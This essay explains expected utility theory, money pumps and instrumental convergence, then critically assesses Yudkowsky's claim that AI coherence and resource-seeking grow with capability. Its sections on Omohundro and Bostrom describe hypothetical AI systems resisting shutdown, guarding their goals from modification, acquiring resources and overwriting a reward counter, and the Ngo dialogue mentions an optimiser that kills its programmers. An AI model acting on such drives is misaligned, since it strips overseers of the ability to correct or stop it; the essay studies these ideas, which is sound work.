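# Coherence and instrumental convergence as predictions that strengthen with capability

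## Expected utility, instrumental goals and the laws of large systems

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect very capable AI systems to show coherence and instrumental convergence, largely regardless of what they are built to do. An agent (anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a program) is coherent if its choices maximise the expected value of a single utility function, a numerical scale of how desirable outcomes are. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources and survival. The same writers often add that both expectations become more reliable as capability grows, and compare this to thermodynamics, whose laws become more exact in larger systems. The economics and physics behind these ideas are much older than the debate about AI.

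### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent that prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. This ranking does not settle whether the agent should give up a sure trip to Bangkok for a lottery ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. That also depends on how strongly the agent prefers each city to the next. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the strength of such preferences by varying the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent between the ticket and the sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

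The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A ticket with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff is 60 per cent, the ticket's expected utility falls to 0.6 and the agent keeps Bangkok.

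The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Moving Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and the ticket at 4.2, and the choice stays the same. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the choice, even if the outcomes keep their ranking. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an expectation of 3 and beats an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which has an expectation of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the ranking, but the second gamble then has an expectation of 5 and wins. Expected utility therefore needs a scale on which the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful, not just their order. Even such a scale gives no absolute amount of utility and no way to compare one agent's utility with another's.

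Expected utility is also not the same as expected money. Someone with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it all on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The refusal is consistent with the theory if, on that person's utility scale, $1,000 is more than a fifth of the way from nothing to $10,000.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason why anyone's preferences should follow this pattern. Their theorem covers preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and it has four axioms.

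- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.

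An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value they maximise. The proof from axioms to function constructs the function, closely following the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best, and we assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the worst and the best, and its utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. By independence, we can then replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery between worst and best. This produces a single lottery between the two, in which the overall chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

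The theorem shows only that some utility function can represent the agent's preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms need not calculate anything or contain anything like a table of utilities. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage removed that limitation in 1954 with a longer set of axioms that imply both a utility function and subjective probabilities, so an observer could in principle infer an agent's beliefs as well as its desires from its preferences.

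All the axioms have critics, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. The best-known challenge to independence is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in the early 1950s. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people now choose the option that could pay $2,500.

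No utility function fits both answers. Write u(x) for the utility of x dollars. The first answer implies, once the part common to both options cancels, that

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second implies the same inequality the other way round. Yet people who answer like this often have a reason ready: in the first choice they could have had a certainty, and in the second they could not. So one may conclude that these people are irrational, or that independence is too strong, or that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" is a different outcome from plain nothing.

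### A money pump

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can be led into losses. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a margin worth more than a dollar to it. It will pay a trader a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then holds A again but is three dollars poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle and take another three dollars each time.

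Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds this version unconvincing because it works only on an agent that considers one trade at a time. Losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last. At the third offer, it would pay to swap B for A. At the second, the real choice is therefore between keeping C and ending up with A, three dollars down. It prefers C, so it would refuse. At the first, the real choice is between A and C less a dollar, and it accepts. The agent makes only one trade and ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

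He fixes this by asking for the money first. The agent again holds A and knows the whole sequence. The first offer is to pay a dollar and keep A, with no further offers. If the agent declines, it may swap A for B and stop there. If it declines again, it may swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that at the last offer it would take C over A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a dollar and B. The agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays. Its foresight leads it to pay, even though it could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

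Gustafsson holds that there are compelling arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

An agent with cyclic preferences can waste resources even when no one trades with it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an agent that prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, using up time and energy, and never reaches a city it prefers to both of the others.

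### Instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Hardly anyone values a completed tax return in itself, but most people file one because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. This example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), shows how one could guess part of a stranger's behaviour without knowing the stranger's final goals.

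A few years earlier, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so any plan that leads to that outcome scores very badly by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more machines and energy, because they allow more chess. The robot will do these things even if no one programs it to value survival or resources for their own sake.

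Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and improve themselves, to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions, and to approximate the rational agent of economics. He also expected them to protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of success from corruption, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. A companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), describes four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

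Omohundro pointed out that whether a system protects its measurements depends on how its designers formulated its goal. A chess robot, for example, might count its victories in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number large, the easiest way is to overwrite the number without playing chess. A robot whose goal is to win actual games would lose information if the register were overwritten, so it has reason to guard against this.

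Bostrom gave the thesis its present name and worded it more carefully. He named five instrumental values and argued that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

- **Self-preservation:** an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
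- **Goal-content integrity:** an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals later on if it still has them.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning and better information make for better decisions.
- **Technological perfection:** better techniques turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition:** matter, energy, space and time are of use in almost any project.

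The fifth can apply even to goals that look modest. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources to check that there are 32, and then to check that the check was right. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent maximises expected utility and has no competing goals, even a very small gain is a reason to continue.

These are claims about an agent's reasons, which other reasons can outweigh. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that a system might rewrite its own goals to make a credible promise, or to save the space taken up by a part of its utility function that will probably never matter. An agent that can't gather resources efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom also doubted that an agent has much general reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, since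 one that expects no clever bookmakers, or declines to bet, loses little by leaving some in place. Omohundro, by contrast, counts the move toward economic rationality as one of the drives, so he expects coherence and the pursuit of resources to come together. Bostrom's five goals do not include coherence as such, and an agent could have most of his reasons for seeking resources even if its preferences remained somewhat inconsistent.

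He also said explicitly that the thesis predicts little in detail. An observer who knows that an agent has reason to seek resources does not necessarily know which resources it will seek or how, and a very intelligent agent may find methods that no observer has thought of. The thesis uses terms such as "resources" informally, and later theorists tried to make them precise in work on power.

### Growing exactness and a ceiling

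The molecules of a gas fly about in all directions, yet the pressure on the wall of the container is steady. Coin tosses show why. The number of heads in N independent tosses of a fair coin has a mean of N/2. Each toss has a variance of 1/4, and the variances add up, so the standard deviation, the count's typical distance from its mean, is √N/2. The relative fluctuation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore 1/√N.

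| Tosses | Expected heads | Typical deviation in heads | Fraction of heads | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 ± 0.05 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 ± 0.005 | 1% |
| 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.5 ± 0.000000000005 | 0.000000001% |

The deviation in the number of heads grows down the table, from five to fifty billion. But it grows only as the square root of N, while the number of heads grows in proportion to N, so the fraction of heads stays closer to one half as N increases. The chance of getting at least 60% heads is about one in 35 with 100 tosses and below one in 10⁸⁶ with 10,000 tosses. The last row is on the scale of ordinary matter, since a little less than half a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules.

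The corresponding idealisation in physics is the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume go to infinity while the density stays fixed. Relative fluctuations then vanish, and pressure and energy become simple functions of temperature and density. A real flask of gas never reaches this limit, but it comes so close that ordinary instruments can't detect the difference.

The square-root rule requires many parts that are independent, or nearly so unless they are close together. If we glue all the coins heads up to one board and toss the board, the fraction of heads is always 0 or 1, however many coins there are. Molecules in a gas affect their neighbours, but under most conditions the influence fades over a short distance and the rule still holds. Near a critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears, the influence reaches much further, and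 fluctuations become large enough to scatter visible light.

The other fact comes from the study of steam engines. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives off the remainder to something cold. In 1824 the French military engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, which is to say an ideal engine that could run equally well backwards. The maximum efficiency, in the form in which a McGraw Hill physics text gives it, is

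(T_H − T_L) / T_H,

where T_H and T_L are the hot and the cold temperature in kelvin. Between 500 K and 300 K this comes to 40 per cent. Of every 100 joules of heat, the engine can turn at most 40 into work.

The University of Virginia's *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency* outlines a proof by contradiction. If an engine had an efficiency of 50 per cent between those temperatures, it could draw 120 joules from the hot side, do 60 joules of work and give off 60 joules to the cold side. Of those 60 joules of work, 40 could drive a Carnot engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, which would take the 60 joules back out of the cold side and deliver 100 joules to the hot side. The cold side would then be unchanged, the hot side would have lost 20 joules, and 20 joules of work would be left over. Together, the two machines would have turned heat from a single source entirely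 into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The proof doesn't depend on pistons, steam or anything else about the first engine's construction, so "no amount of machine design" can get around the result.

The thermodynamic limit and the Carnot bound are different kinds of fact. The thermodynamic limit describes how the behaviour of a whole system approaches a definite value as a quantity, N, increases. The Carnot bound sets a maximum efficiency for every engine, good or bad, and contains no quantity whose growth would bring an engine closer to that maximum. An engine that runs at 5 per cent efficiency between 500 K and 300 K fully satisfies the bound, and whether the next model reaches 30 per cent depends on friction, leaks, heat losses and the builders' skill.

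## The claim that some predictions improve as AI becomes more capable

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it would be extremely hard. Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more optimistic. They kept returning to consequentialism, which Yudkowsky uses to mean choosing actions according to the outcomes they lead to.

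Yudkowsky compared people who hope to build a very capable AI without consequentialism to inventors of perpetual motion machines. If someone talks these inventors out of one design, they come back with a more complicated one. He imagined an inventor asking why their engine should obey the laws of thermodynamics when it isn't one of the Carnot engines in the physics textbook.

Yudkowsky saw the same structure in human beings. People can find food in very different environments, so something in them must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food. He accepted that human brains contain only fragments of consequentialism, but held that their outputs work "only insofar as they shadow consequentialism". A cat may not search through plans at all, but its brain changes a little after each failed hunt, and over time these changes all come to favour catching the mouse.

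Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for humans to look at. Yudkowsky replied that a plan is a path to an outcome, whatever produced it. He suggested imagining a mindless time machine that produces whichever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. In his view the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all", and the details don't matter. A real AI would be weaker than the time machine, which could in effect pick winning lottery numbers. But he argued that if humans can see a way for a superintelligent AI to make a certain number of paperclips, they should expect it to make at least that many.

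The time machine is effective by stipulation, so we need an argument about how real AI systems develop before we can predict that they will come to resemble it as they improve.

### How optimisation could produce coherence

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* contains such an argument. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. The argument has four steps:

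1. If an agent's choices fit no single utility function and set of probabilities, then in some situations it will do something that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour wherever a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. Any AI powerful enough to matter will have undergone strong and general optimisation.
4. Once an agent has no harmful incoherence that humans can see, humans should reason about it as if it were coherent.

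AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, words the conclusion as "advanced AI will maximize EU, roughly".

Arbital illustrates the link between incoherence and loss with a variant of Allais's puzzle. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99. Gamble A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, gamble B pays $5 million on 91 to 99, and both pay nothing otherwise. Someone who holds A but prefers B pays a penny to switch. The first die then shows that the number is in the nineties. A now pays $1 million for certain, while B has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing. Many people now prefer the certainty, so they would pay another penny to switch back, spending two cents in total to hold the gamble they started with. Like the simplest money pump, the example works only on someone who doesn't look ahead.

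Optimisation can remove this behaviour even if nobody understands decision theory. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, or its programmers may notice and change it. Arbital claims that agents become more coherent as further optimisation makes them more capable, but it doesn't estimate how much coherence a given amount of optimisation produces.

The third step is a separate prediction about how people will build AI. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two reasons for it. Practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve strong optimisation, and they expect an agent that becomes powerful to optimise itself. They allow for an exception, in which developers pour computing power into known algorithms and somehow prevent the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky once put the probability of this step at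 75 per cent. If the step fails, the argument doesn't apply to the systems it is about.

Even a highly optimised agent can't be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. For example, a perfectly coherent agent would never give two statements together a higher probability than either one alone. Suppose someone asks an AI how likely a theorem is, and then how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the AI could give the pair a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone, even though it has received no new evidence from outside.

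Arbital therefore makes the weaker claim that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large incoherence in advance, because an advanced agent could also find any incoherence simple enough for humans to find, and would remove it. This claim depends on human ability as well as the agent's, so an AI's incoherences could become harder for humans to predict without its choices coming any closer to fitting a single utility function. The AI could also keep incoherences that humans can predict, if they do too little harm to its goals to be worth removing. Arbital adds that the argument may not apply to some designs, and that a safe method of building AI shouldn't rely on coherence without further safeguards.

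### How efficiency could produce shared strategies

GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence* gives a different basis for the claim that instrumental convergence strengthens with capability. It argues that convergence "becomes truer" as agents become more instrumentally efficient. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if it never misses a better strategy that humans can see. In the article's example, two very powerful chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a chess problem in the same way when humans can also solve it, because the weak engines' quirks may lead them to different solutions.

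However, both engines aim for checkmate, so the example shows only that efficiency removes quirks among agents with the same goal. Agents with different goals will behave alike only if their best strategies also overlap. GreaterWrong illustrates this with a machine on a distant planet, made of metal pipes and superconducting cables. A visitor who didn't know the machine's purpose could still guess that someone built it to move matter and energy efficiently, because so many goals require moving them.

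By the same article's rule of thumb, a type of strategy is convergent if at least 90 per cent of utility functions appear to favour it. Suppose the figure for gathering resources is exactly 90 per cent, and that an agent is equally likely to have any of these utility functions. A weak agent might fail to gather resources through incompetence, and greater efficiency removes such failures. But greater efficiency also makes an agent whose goals don't favour gathering resources more reliable at not gathering them. The prediction that an agent will gather resources can therefore approach 90 per cent accuracy, but greater capability can't raise it above that.

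Coherence has no such ceiling, because the argument for it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The ceiling for instrumental convergence depends on which goals AI systems have, and developers don't pick goals at random. So GreaterWrong's article presents convergence as a fact about the range of possible agents, not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. Developers might deliberately make an AI that doesn't seek resources, although the article describes this as a special case that would take engineering effort.

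### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A more capable agent's individual actions could also become harder to predict. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge couldn't write a convincing story about a person with superhuman intelligence, because he would have needed that intelligence himself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue. But according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident of a chess program's power, they become surer that it will win, even though they become less sure of its next move.

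Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to separate predicting an agent's moves from predicting the outcome. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and the observer has no idea which is best, each gets 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

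The observer should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found a better move than the one the observer thought best, so the observer's prospects get worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered.

In chess, people have measured how well strength predicts results. Under the Elo system, which many chess organisations use, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

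E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula applies to people and programs without any knowledge of how they choose their moves. Part of its success is built in, since ratings come from the results of earlier games. Still, a single number that summarises past games predicts future ones, and the prediction becomes more reliable as the gap widens.

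The chess prediction works because everyone knows what each player is trying to do. Outside chess, an observer may not know an AI's goal. Greater capability then makes it more certain that the AI will get something it wants, but doesn't tell the observer what that is. Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill part of this gap. In some domains, capability also makes no difference past a certain point. Any competent adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligent opponent would only draw.

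### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, treat some predictions about AI as much more reliable than others in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes the passage from the book's introduction that distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls". It is easy to predict that a person won't win tomorrow's lottery, even though nobody can say which numbers they will choose or which will come up. It is also easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can say where each of its molecules will be ten minutes after it falls in.

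The book's second part tells a story in which AI causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They are much more confident about the ending than about the route, just as someone watching Deep Blue play chess is more confident about who will win than about which moves it will make.

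The lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because we can count the possible outcomes and know how likely they are. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million combinations, and the organisers design the draw to make each one equally likely. Nearly all arrangements of the molecules in the glass look like lukewarm water. Only the prediction about the ice becomes safer as the system grows, since a handful of molecules could briefly return to an ordered pattern by chance. An equally easy prediction about AI would need some account of which systems developers could produce and how likely each one is. AI training isn't designed to make every possible system equally likely, as a lottery draw is.

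A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three open questions behind the book's central claim: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answer to any of them could change the final outcome as well as the events leading to it.

Dates are even harder to predict. In his second 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial products. Driverless taxis have since spread to several American cities.

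### A standard or a limit

The comparison with physics can support two claims about expected utility. Expected utility may be a standard that every effective system must approximate, like the Carnot efficiency, or a regularity that becomes exact in a limit, like the steady pressure of a gas.

Expected utility can be interpreted as a standard for the best an agent can do given its beliefs and utility function. Yudkowsky's remarks about Carnot engines and shadowing consequentialism fit this interpretation. If a system reliably brings about some outcome across many environments, its behaviour must come close to what a maximiser would do there. But like the Carnot efficiency, this standard can't be used to predict how close future systems will come to it.

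The claim also applies only where the system is effective. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining many memorised patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He thought an AI that learned to do most useful things at a superhuman level would very likely generalise to taking over the world, but he also said that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little". The Carnot bound, in contrast, rules out any engine that exceeds its efficiency limit, whatever the design.

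The claim that predictions improve with capability depends on a comparison with a limit law, which must meet four requirements. It needs a limiting quantity, whose growth makes the prediction more reliable. It needs a proof or measurement of how fast the prediction improves. It must hold regardless of the system's internal details, or at least for a class of systems that we can identify beforehand. Finally, people must be able to check it at finite size, because no real system reaches the limit. The table applies these requirements to coin tosses, chess, and the two claims about AI as stated on Arbital and GreaterWrong.

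| Requirement | Coin tosses | Chess results | Coherence | Resource-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting quantity | Number of tosses, N | Gap in ratings | Optimisation, with no unit | Efficiency, with no unit |
| Rate | Relative fluctuation of 1/√N | Elo formula | None | None, with a ceiling set by the mix of goals |
| Independence from internal details | Any fair, independent coins | Any player, human or program | Most designs, with exceptions | Most designs and goals, with exceptions |
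| Checks at finite size | Any number of tosses | Very many rated games | Humans and natural selection, in hindsight | Chess engines that share a goal |

The most serious gap is the lack of a unit for measuring capability. Writers who expect coherence to grow speak of intelligence, computing power, optimisation and efficiency, sometimes as if these always rose together. But one can rise without the others. Yudkowsky and Bagiński describe an exception in which an AI gains a great deal of computing power without having gone through general optimisation. Someone who found that a larger model was no more coherent than a smaller one could not tell whether the prediction had failed or the wrong quantity had grown.

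The mechanism is different too. The fraction of heads settles down because independent deviations cancel out, whereas Arbital's argument relies on a process that finds losses and corrects them, as a chess player does after studying a defeat. The speed of that process depends on how often an incoherence causes a loss, how large the loss is, and whether anything in training or in the AI itself responds to it. If one flaw in training causes many incoherent choices, they may be correlated, like the coins glued to one board, and all disappear when someone fixes the flaw or all remain if nobody does.

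### Ngo's request for successful predictions

In the second dialogue, Ngo asked what successful predictions supported expected utility theory, and whether economics supplied any. He thought it would be strange if a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can yet verify gave no insight into anything people can verify now.

Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was deeper evidence than economics, since natural selection had shaped humans to run around the savanna, yet they went to the moon. He added that the theory rarely yields new predictions, because people can usually make the same ones from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that humans enjoy sex. He said that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, but a sceptic will object that everybody already knew it. Expected utility similarly predicts that if a regulation stops someone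 from making money one way, they will look for another.

Ngo agreed that most of a powerful theory's predictions won't be new. But people have also derived novel predictions from evolution, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed this one to be. His example from probability theory was the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent quantities behave. Yudkowsky answered that he could then count every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory. That seemed to him too easy, and not very relevant to whether such structures appear inside an AGI.

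He did make one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to value outcomes to different degrees and treat possible futures as more or less likely. When its plans compete for limited resources, he expects it will usually allocate the resources by roughly multiplying these two weights. Ngo pointed out that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. This prediction is still better than Arbital's, because researchers can look for the weights and check whether the network multiplies them, without relying on how coherent it appears to humans.

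Yudkowsky also argued that there were only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He said that anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo argued instead that if there are only two examples, it is a major omission that nobody has used Yudkowsky's theory to make successful predictions about them.

Yudkowsky then conceded that his position was weaker than a physicist's. If this were thermodynamics, he said, "we wouldn't even be having this debate," because he would tell people that they were describing a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has a guess about which way is north but would be wrong to walk as confidently as someone with a detailed map.

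Yudkowsky's concession rules out the strongest reading of his earlier remarks. The analogy with engines may help people notice one pattern in many systems, but it gives predictions about AI none of the certainty of thermodynamics. Ngo objected that a theory can fit everything already known and still mislead people about what comes next, and Yudkowsky gave no example that answered this objection. Ngo didn't show that the theory was wrong, however, or produce a capable system that violated it.

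In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky thought abilities would generalise, because humans design cars without a part of the brain that evolved for designing cars. Language models such as GPT-3 generalised even further than he had argued, as he noted in the first dialogue. That suggests that different abilities share a common structure, but the structure need not be expected utility, so the result does not test expected utility directly.

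In the same period, Yudkowsky concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Researchers then obtained powerful systems much sooner by applying far more computing power to neural networks. Yudkowsky thought his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that arguments about consequentialism could have the same problem if something else mattered more in the messy period before AI became strongly consequentialist.

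### A test on bacteria

After the second dialogue appeared online, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed predictions of the kind Ngo had asked for. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources. It often has one chemical pathway that turns resource A into resource B and another that does the reverse, since either may be plentiful in its surroundings. Running both pathways at once would waste energy, so the bacterium should suppress one, depending on which resource is more abundant.

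Utility theory extends this to any number of resources and reactions. Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, it should be possible to assign a value to each resource such that the bacterium suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more in total than its outputs. Suppose that turning A into B uses energy worth e, and that turning B into A uses none. If the bacterium runs both reactions, the values have to satisfy

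v(B) ≥ v(A) + e and v(A) ≥ v(B).

Together these imply that e is zero or less, so no set of values fits unless energy has no positive value to the bacterium. The loop is a chemical version of a money pump.

A test of *expected* utility needs resources that an organism stores for later, such as fat. The value of stored fat should be a weighted sum of its values in the different environments the organism may encounter. The weights should be the same for every stored resource, because they function as the probabilities of those environments.

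Wentworth offered these as advance predictions because he had seen no experimental results on them. Biochemists have long known the simplest case. They call this kind of wasteful loop a futile cycle, and cells usually limit it by regulating the two directions. Wentworth's new claim is that a single set of values fits a bacterium's whole metabolism.

Wentworth expected some exceptions, especially in cell signalling networks, where a cell may burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. If a bacterium appeared to waste resources, he would first look for a useful function that biologists had missed. One reader objected that this seemed to protect the theory from ever being proved wrong. Wentworth replied that the theory predicts such a function exists, and that a search that found nothing would count heavily against it. Physicists would similarly look for a hidden source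 of energy if an engine seemed to beat the Carnot efficiency. Wentworth's reply is fair as long as researchers decide in advance how thorough the search has to be.

If the predictions held, they would support expected utility as a standard that natural selection approximates. They wouldn't show that coherence grows with capability, because the test doesn't compare weaker optimisation with stronger. Comparing species could test this, because selection works more effectively in large populations, where chance has less influence on which genes spread. As a rough rule, selection can't remove a trait that lowers fitness by much less than one divided by the effective population size, which is the number of individuals that effectively contribute to the next generation. If optimisation removes incoherence in the way Arbital describes, species with larger effective populations should have less waste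 that serves no purpose. Biologists can estimate both the waste and the population size.

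## A theorem about agents whose guarantee tightens with capability

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate world model, meaning a model that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The paper also gives the rate at which the guaranteed accuracy rises with the length of the goals the agent can achieve. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it without building a model first. The theorem shows that this can't fully explain agents that achieve many different multi-step goals.

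### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability, which doesn't depend on earlier events. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and never chooses its actions at random.

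A subgoal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or several alternative sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed at such a goal 60 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to be built in a particular way or its preferences to satisfy any axioms.

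### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal with two branches. The robot must either raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it more than k times in ten. Its first movement shows which branch it has chosen. The rest of the environment doesn't affect the best possible chance of success on either branch, because the robot can always return to the closed door and there is no time limit.

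| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right arm |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at k = 3. The observer hasn't watched any of the ten pushes, but divides 3 by 10 and gets 0.3.

A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must choose a branch whose chance is at least 90 per cent of the better branch's. The worse branch falls far short of this at both k = 2 and k = 3, so this robot also switches at 3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

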